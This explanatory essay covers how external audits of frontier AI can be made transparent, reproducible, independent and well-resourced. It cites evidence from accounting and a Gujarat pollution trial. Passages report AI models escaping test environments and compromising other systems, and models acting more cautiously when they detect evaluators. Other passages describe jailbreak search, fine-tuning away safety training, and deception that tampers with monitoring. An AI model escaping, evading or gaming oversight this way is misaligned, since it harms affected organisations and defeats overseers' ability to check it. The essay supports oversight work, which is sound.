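# Credible external audits of AI systems: transparency, reproducibility and cumulative knowledge

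## What an external audit is and what would make it believable

In an external audit of an AI system, a party outside the company that makes the system examines the system or the company against a stated question or standard. The company being audited is the auditee. Other industries have long relied on external audits. Outside accountants check a firm's financial statements, and outside assessors test its computer security and its handling of personal data. AI companies have mostly judged their own technology, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*.

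That may soon change, because on 29 September 2026 six large AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outsiders, and they have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December. Anyone who relies on the resulting reports will want to know how openly the auditor and the company describe the work (transparency), whether somebody else could check the result (reproducibility), and whether the next audit can build on this one (cumulative knowledge).

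A company's own testing is not an external audit, however careful it is, because the people who run it report to the managers who want to release the product. Tests by contractors are not external audits either, though the distinction is harder to draw because contractors are outside parties. Companies hire specialists to attack a model before release or to write difficult test questions. The specialists work on the company's question and give the results to the company, and readers learn of them only if the company passes them on. An auditor, by contrast, decides what its own report will say. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists "full editorial control" among its conditions for credible evaluation. Being paid by the company does not by itself make a firm a contractor rather than an auditor, since companies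 also pay the accountants who audit their books. Earlier work for the company can, however. Desai gives the case of an evaluator that helped to design the safety controls it later reviews, which makes it a contractor reviewing its own work on those controls.

Audits also differ in what they examine. Suppose a company's chatbot should decline to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. An auditor might study the model's behaviour by measuring how often the chatbot declines. If the company has announced that its chatbot declines 95% of such requests, the auditor might instead study that claim, checking whether it is true and whether the company had good grounds for making it. The auditor might also study the company's practices, such as whether it repeats the test before every release and holds the release back when the rate falls. Evidence about one of these reveals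 rather little about the others, because a model can behave well despite careless practices or badly despite good ones.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, divides the validation of a claim into three questions: what the company claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. Suppose the company tested only blunt requests in English. An auditor could confirm the 95% figure and still find the claim unsupported, because the claim covers requests in any language and any disguise. Social scientists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is said to measure.

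### Three ways to check a figure

"Replicable" can mean several different checks, which an invented example helps to distinguish. An auditor sends a chatbot 500 requests for phishing emails, records the replies, and judges 430 of them to be refusals, a rate of 86%.

In a *reproduction*, a second team applies the first team's written rule for what counts as a refusal to the recorded replies and checks whether it also counts 430. The team doesn't need access to the chatbot. A *re-run* means sending the same 500 requests to the same version of the chatbot again. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a second count of 421 would be unsurprising, but a count of 350 would suggest that something about the system or its settings had changed. In a *replication*, a team studies the same question again with newly collected data, new requests or a later version of the chatbot.

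| Check | What stays the same | What is new | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The recorded replies and the scoring rule | The people doing the analysis | A slip in the counting, or a rule too vague to apply twice |
| Re-run | The requests and the version of the chatbot | The replies | Chance, different settings, or a version that is not really the same |
| Replication | The question | The data, the requests or the version | A first finding narrower than it looked, or a real change in behaviour |

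How long outsiders can repeat the audit depends on who holds the model. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model, keep it, and run the 500 requests again in ten years. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the company's service, so they can rerun the requests only while the company still serves that version. After that, the recorded replies are the only way to check the 86%, if the auditor kept them.

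For knowledge to accumulate, an audit's findings must be sound and also comparable enough that a later audit can confirm, correct or extend them. Suppose a second auditor tests next year's version with 500 new requests and counts 355 refusals, or 71%. The chatbot seems much more willing to help fraudsters than it was in the first audit, when the refusal rate was fifteen points higher, but the two auditors counted refusals differently. The first included any reply that opened with a warning, even if the phishing email followed, while the second included only replies that contained no email. If the first auditor's replies were kept, the second can score them again under the stricter rule. If 365 of them then count as refusals, or 73%, the drop shrinks to two points, well within the range of chance. If the replies were not kept, nobody can tell how much of the fifteen-point drop came from a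 change in the chatbot and how much from the change in scoring.

### Whose transparency

"Transparency" in this field can refer to what the audited company discloses about its system or to what the auditor discloses about the audit. The company's disclosures cover which version was running, how the company trained it, what safeguards surround it and what has gone wrong with it. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, the access the company gave them and the terms of their engagement, and it asks companies to help them do so.

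How much an auditor can see is separate from how much the auditor publishes. A researcher with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, can publish every request and reply and still be unable to say which version of the model answered. Readers can then check the arithmetic without knowing which version the results describe. A company can also open its files to an auditor who publishes only a one-page verdict. That auditor may know exactly what happened, but readers have to take the verdict on trust.

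Developers and auditors both have good reasons to keep some things secret. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) discuss developers' concerns about privacy and security alongside evaluators' need to protect held-out test sets. These are test items that an auditor keeps secret so that no company can train a model on them. In the phishing example, an auditor who publishes all 500 requests makes the audit easy to re-run now but may spoil next year's audit, because the next version of the chatbot may have been trained on those requests. Its refusal rate would then rise even if it were no more likely to refuse other phishing requests.

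The three requirements depend on one another and sometimes conflict. Transparency makes the other two possible, since nobody can repeat a method that the auditor has not described or compare two figures whose definitions are unknown. It cannot replace them, because a candid account of the method lets a reader spot a bad design but not fifty miscounted replies. Reproducibility does not rule out selective reporting. A script that returns 86% on anybody's computer may use 500 requests that the auditor picked out of 5,000 because they gave a tidy answer, and nothing in the script would show this. Many psychologists now record their plans before they collect data because earlier findings in their field failed to replicate. Agreement among audits is no guarantee either, since ten audits that use the same flawed test set will agree even if their results are wrong. An eleventh with fresh requests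 would expose the flaw, but only if the earlier ten described their methods clearly enough for their auditors to see why the results differed.

### The White House accord

These questions have become urgent because US President Donald Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatory companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House's later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI.

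According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord sets out four layers for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they turn up;
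- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the others.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

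The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that came out of a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

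Desai complains that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with work of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the complaint is still valid. Accounts also differ on what is audited. In Mascellino's, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is an audit of practices. In The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which sounds like an audit of behaviour. In the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which suggests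 something continuous. An auditor could do any one of these well without doing the other two. None of these accounts mentions a duty to publish, and under the accord the findings go to a committee of the company's board.

### Professional judgement or public evidence

People who agree that outsiders should examine AI companies still disagree about why anyone should believe the results. One answer is the auditor's standing. Miles Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that transparency alone is not enough, and that trust has to come from qualified professionals who see confidential material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the same case from the perspective of a company being audited. Some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially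 sensitive. In October, Anthropic therefore began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, so the public gets evidence and reasoned conclusions from people who have seen more than the public can.

The other answer is evidence that someone else can check. Holz's *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?*, starts from a series of incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but adds that outside them "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened." Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a related objection in its title. Even if an auditor reads every file, readers of the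 report have only the auditor's word for what the files showed.

Holz's incidents are a fair test of both answers, and they favour the professionals only on access. Public testing of released chatbots could not have uncovered an escape from a private test environment, and it cannot reach company practices or unreleased models either. An auditor working inside the company might have discovered the escape, and could certainly have examined the logs and verified the company's account. But the auditor's presence would not have let anyone else reproduce the finding, so a misreading of the logs would have gone uncorrected.

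Accountants' opinions raise the same worry in principle, but people rely on them every day, and a clean opinion means that the accounts follow a rulebook the reader can look up. By contrast, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often work with limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. For now, then, readers of AI audits have to rely on the auditor's personal judgement more than readers of financial audits do.

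Several people Krywko interviewed doubt that this judgement would survive if outside evaluators were embedded in AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay of 12 September. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Amodei's proposal also lets Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction to become "a political and commercial question." These are predictions, and nobody has yet watched such an arrangement run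 for long, but someone reading a published conclusion could not detect the failure they describe.

Chiodo also argues, more practically, that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they get nothing done. This supports both the embedding of auditors and the Brookings title. Talking to engineers is probably the quickest way to learn how a company works, but conversations are among the hardest kinds of evidence for anyone else to check afterwards.

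Public checking has problems even with released chatbots, where it should work best. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious, with longer and more critical reasoning behind them. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this sign is no longer visible in newer models. If a chatbot refuses more often when its testers appear to be professionals, every re-run by similar testers will confirm a refusal rate that does not hold for ordinary customers. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour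 when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past conversations do not let anyone anticipate new problems.

Which answer deserves more weight depends on what is being audited. An auditor who has measured the behaviour of a released model seldom has a good excuse for withholding the scoring rule, the name of the version tested or, at least from other qualified teams, the model's replies. A bare percentage should count for little, even from a distinguished firm. When the audit covers a company's practices, or a model that nobody outside can access, the public cannot check the work and must rely to some extent on professionals.

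Even then, the "others" who can check could be a second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality, who goes through the first one's records and tries to reach the same conclusions. Similarly, the AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ. Readers would still not see the logs, but they would learn whether somebody with no stake in the first verdict had tried to overturn it. The first auditor can also publish its question, its plan, the terms of its access, and the number and subject of the passages the company struck out, without revealing any secrets. Stan's list of commitments includes none of this, so a company can meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract with a single auditor whose records no one else will ever see.

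## Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, negotiates any fee and decides whether to invite the same auditor back. Accountants and factory inspection firms have long worked on similar terms. There is good evidence on how this arrangement affects findings, although most of it comes from outside AI.

### How incentives reach the findings

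An auditor can usually please a client without lying, because an audit consists of small decisions that could reasonably go either way, such as which requests to send, whether an ambiguous reply counts as a refusal, and whether to ask a third time for a missing document. If 40 of the 500 replies in the phishing example are borderline, an auditor who counts them all as refusals adds eight percentage points to the refusal rate. None of those decisions would be dishonest on its own, and the auditor may not notice that they all favor the company.

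A fee gives the auditor a reason to favour the client, and the prospect of future fees gives a stronger one, since a client who stays for ten years is worth far more than this year's contract. Unpaid auditors who study unreleased models also have a reason to avoid displeasing the company, because they need it to grant them access again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, is unusually frank about this. METR writes that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the pilot's design and some judgements. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it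 thought neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report, but readers know about these concessions only because METR listed them.

Job offers put pressure on individuals more than on organisations. AI companies want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models, often for much more than a nonprofit can pay. An evaluator who hopes for an offer might go easy on the company or try to impress it by finding something serious, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain. The bias from owning shares is easier to predict. An auditor who owns part of the company loses money if the findings are bad enough, and one who owns part of a rival may gain. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend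 on it financially or operationally.

Influence is harder to judge when a donor holds a stake in an AI company and also pays an evaluator's running costs. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such donors need not ask for anything, since an evaluator can guess what would embarrass them. But many donors in this field give because they fear AI, and they might welcome an alarming report. Donors may influence the choice of questions more than the verdicts, with more money going to the study of catastrophes than of everyday harms.

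### The Gujarat trial

To measure how far such pressures distort findings, a researcher has to know the truth independently of the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in Gujarat, India, that made this possible. The trial followed 473 industrial plants for two years. State rules required the plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

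Duflo and colleagues left about half of the plants under those rules and changed several things at once for the rest. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat a random share of the auditors' measurements (called back-checks). In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. An auditor in this group could not win a plant's business by being lenient, and one who made up a reading might have to explain it.

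Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. They reported 7% of plants in violation for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the back-checks found 59%. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors chosen and paid by the factory were therefore about five times as likely to do so, not "80% more likely" to give a falsely rosy picture, as a Harvard Business School summary for managers says. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new terms, which suggests that the terms were mostly at fault, rather than a few dishonest people.

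The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, according to measurements the researchers took themselves after the trial. The worst polluters, which were most at risk of regulatory penalties, made the largest cuts.

Every plant in the trial's reformed group had a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial does not show how much each reform contributed. In particular, it does not show that paying auditors from a central fund would work if companies still chose them.

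The lesson about incentives applies to AI well enough, because AI auditors also depend on the companies they report on. Back-checks are harder. A second team with the same instrument can check how much dust a chimney gives off. A chatbot's refusal rate on a fixed set of requests can be checked nearly as well, as long as the company still serves that version. Many of the most important questions about frontier AI can't be checked by repeating a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had in the past. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of around twice as fast, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark estimate behind it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending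 on the assumptions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well and that the team was not unanimous. An auditor with a reason to prefer one end of such a range could report a figure from that end, and no second measurement would show that anything was wrong.

Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution, a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding them, and enough competent auditors to assign them to plants at random. Few of the things that auditors examine at AI companies are subject to comparable legal limits. An honest audit might therefore inform the public without making any model safer.

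### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves, as accountants did with their early rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, is a network of twelve organisations. On 4 December 2025 it published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard with a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes it as covering independence, access and transparency, and says that METR staff contributed to it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also helped to write it.

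The access condition requires the evaluator to obtain enough access and resources for the job. SecureBio applies it by testing pre-release versions configured as closely as possible to those customers will use, with the same tools and reasoning settings. For transparency, evaluators can publish the completed checklist with their findings, as METR did with its *Frontier Risk Report*. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the two conditions on independence. Under section 2.2, the company that provides the system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist's prompts for this second condition include questions about equity, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds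 in the evaluator, and about whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

The first condition is stricter than the second. It excludes any evaluator under the company's control, but an evaluator with a serious conflict of interest can meet the second condition by disclosing it, leaving readers to decide how much to discount the findings.

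The AI Evaluator Forum letter of September 2026, on evaluators who work inside a company, sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and evaluators should accept no reward that depends on what they find.
2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints.
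3. Besides disclosing their methods and terms, evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and to publish, subject to a narrow and time-limited redaction process.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments.

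The first condition goes further than AEF-1's rule on control, since a company can be an evaluator's biggest customer without controlling it. It could also exclude some current evaluators. Anthropic lists the consulting company Accenture among its evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio. Accenture advises businesses on adopting AI, so readers of its findings need to know how much other business it does with Anthropic. The letter does not define "significant". It also permits ordinary fees, as long as they do not depend on the result. It would therefore have permitted the system in Gujarat, where the fees that plants paid for audits did not officially depend on passing.

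The fourth condition comes closest to the problem that METR described, but a company can punish an evaluator without suing anyone or canceling a grant. It can choose another evaluator the next year and give a plausible reason.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman's essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026) argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and has funded a large part of AI safety research. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at a philanthropy within the movement. Rajiv Dattani sits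 on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The forum's list of signatories to the open letter also identifies him as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

Ties like these do not show that anyone has slanted a finding. In a field this young, nearly everyone who knows how to test a frontier model has worked for an AI company or for a group with the same few donors. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, not anyone's intentions, and proposes a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Staff are to write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published them. Bak-Coleman then asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on money from a charity founded by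 oil investors. I think most would be suspicious, though the comparison leaves out the donors who fund evaluators because they fear the technology.

The second essay, of 3 December, is more specific. People involved in the forum had replied to the first by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and the essay sets out what the standard would miss. The prompt about staff who "simultaneously" work for the company leaves out those who have just left it, those who recently consulted for it and those who are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

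- One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to the published safety documentation for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

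The first example is the most serious, but it reflects worse on the standard than on METR's candour. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered something the checklist did not ask for. A less scrupulous evaluator could have ticked the same box without disclosing the talks.

Another gap is that Section 2.2 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the assessor but does not forbid its rivals from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work on that ground. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

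The essay also describes an invented case in which a co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from the charity of the company's main investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose conflicts surely would, if he took it seriously. Specific prompts are useful mainly for people who would rather not disclose, because hiding a conflict then requires a false statement instead of just an omission.

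METR's published work is the best available evidence against the charge of capture. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that risks from automated AI research were low and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Among other faults, METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey used in the argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more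 informative. In Gujarat, figures just under a limit exposed the auditors' misreporting, whereas here the company produced such a figure and the outside evaluator objected to it.

An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written those reviews. They do not rule out milder bias, such as the omissions METR admitted to in its pilot, and the November assessment gives readers little way to check for it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Without it, readers can only guess how much the job talks affected the assessment. By METR's own test, a reasonable outsider would probably trust the assessment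 somewhat less because of those talks, and taking one person off the team would have been a small loss by comparison.

### Ways to loosen the tie

The simplest reform is to change who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and small to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies, would convene its founding members and provide the first money. This would at least stop an evaluator's income from depending on a single company. But if the association also chose who received grants, evaluators would have to stay on good terms with all of the companies, so the people who allocate the money should not answer to those who contribute it.

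The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and takes the choice of auditor away from the company. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from industry, help new auditing firms start, and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning auditors. Of the AI proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat design. The main difference is that companies would opt in to the fees, whereas a plant in Gujarat could not avoid an audit because it disliked the terms. Companies that expect bad results have the most reason to stay out, so the scheme would need to penalize staying out or offer a benefit that companies could not get elsewhere.

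Random assignment is also harder when few organisations can do the work. An expert in biological weapons cannot stand in for a specialist in computer security, and each subject may have only two or three qualified teams. Even so, if one of three teams were chosen by lot and the company could not veto the choice, no team would depend on the company's goodwill to get the work. If the chosen team had a real conflict of interest, for example because its members had just left the company, the clearinghouse would have to draw again.

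Accreditation deals with competence more than with incentives. Gujarat's auditors already needed official certification but still reported false readings. An accrediting body can reject firms that do not know how to test a model and threaten to strike off those that cheat, but the threat deters little unless somebody looks for cheating. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. A weak auditor's approval might protect the company in this way, because the company could show it to a court or a customer.

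Auditors therefore need to be audited too. In US accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms' past audits and can penalise the firms. An equivalent body for AI could select completed audits at random and have a second team repeat the tests, or review the records where there are no tests to repeat. This would catch careless or invented measurements more reliably than it would catch convenient judgements, because a range of answers can be defensible, as in METR's assessment.

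When an audit's conclusion depends on judgement, having several auditors helps only if they answer the same question. Anthropic has three evaluators, but if METR studies automated research and SecureBio studies biological risks, each conclusion still rests on one team. Auditors who share donors or hope for jobs at the same company may also lean the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed. A second team with different funders, working on the question where judgement matters most, would probably help more than three teams on separate topics.

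### Who may audit, in law

AI evaluators are not bound by conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from selling most kinds of consulting to a listed company whose books it audits, and from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to hire any. The clearinghouse remains a proposal, which calls for Congress to act on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The same concern applies to the clearinghouse, although politicians would have less to interfere with in a body that assigns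 auditors by lot than in one that writes the verdicts.

The European Union has gone somewhat further. Its code of practice asks companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified" independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search early and find nobody suitable. Under the second exception, a strict definition of a qualified evaluator could exempt a company by leaving it with nobody to hire, while a loose one would admit almost anyone. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, held a workshop on evaluator qualifications and published the results in a non-binding report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

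### Questions to ask about an auditor

Until such rules exist, readers have to make their own enquiries. An auditor who has nothing to hide can answer most of these in a page:

- Who chose the auditor, and could the company have refused a different one?
- Who paid, and what share of the auditor's income comes from this company? Free computing and free use of models count as income.
- Does the auditor sell the company anything else, or did it help to design what it is now judging? METR, for example, also helps AI companies to develop their safety policies.
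- What does the auditor need from the company next year, and who decides whether it gets it?
- In the past four years, has anyone on the team worked for the company or a competitor, consulted for one, or discussed a job with one? What part did that person play in the audit?
- Do the auditor, its staff, their close relatives or its main donors own shares in the company or a competitor?
- Has the auditor ever published a conclusion that one of its auditees disliked, and did that company let it back in?
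- If the main finding were wrong, who besides the auditor and the company would be able to find out?

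## Agreeing on access and the right to publish

Even an auditor with no ties to the company can report only on what the company lets it see, and can publish only what the contract allows. The two sides usually agree on access and publication rights in private before testing begins.

### What each kind of access can support

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn a request into a reply through a long series of calculations, whose intermediate results are called activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of this an auditor can observe. With black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model gave each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect everything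 inside the model and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). "Outside-the-box" access covers the rest, including training data, code, documents and the company's own test results. As far as Casper and colleagues knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked with black-box queries and a few documents.

They mainly object that black-box testing can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. If 500 requests for phishing emails all fail, the next one may still succeed, and nobody could send every possible request. White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which small changes to a request would make the model more likely to comply. The resulting requests often look like gibberish, so a human tester is unlikely to find them. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which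 are closed models, were found by searching open-weight models in this way.

Sometimes an auditor can also find evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose the worry is that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't, while a white-box auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than the conversations, but it isn't proof, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

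Fine-tuning reveals what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Researchers have undone almost all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. For the phishing chatbot, different claims call for different access:

| Claim | Access it needs | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot declined 430 of these 500 requests | Black-box queries | Whether other wordings would get through |
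| The model itself declines, without help from a separate filter | Permission to switch the filter off | Whether a determined attacker could still persuade it |
| The model cannot write a convincing phishing email even without its safety training | A version without that training, or fine-tuning | Whether better fine-tuning would have brought the skill out |
| The company runs this test before every release and acts on the result | Release records and interviews with staff | Whether the records are complete |

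Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining access to the model with information and time. The lowest, AL1, is black-box access that no ordinary customer has. It includes a version of the model without safety training, the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch filters off, so it could support the first two claims in the table and much of the third. If a report mentions only "black-box access", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditors had AL1 or just the access a customer has. AL2 adds fine-tuning and word probabilities, and AL3 adds full access to the model's internals, details of the training data and complete internal test reports.

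All three levels assume that evaluators have at least 20 business days, but those evaluating Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or re-run failed ones, and extra documents are of little use if they have no time to read them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas access levels describe what the company provides. The cost figures are the paper's own very rough estimates.

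| Level | Typical time and access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some documents and interviews | Practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internals, sampled logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
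| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that tampers with the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

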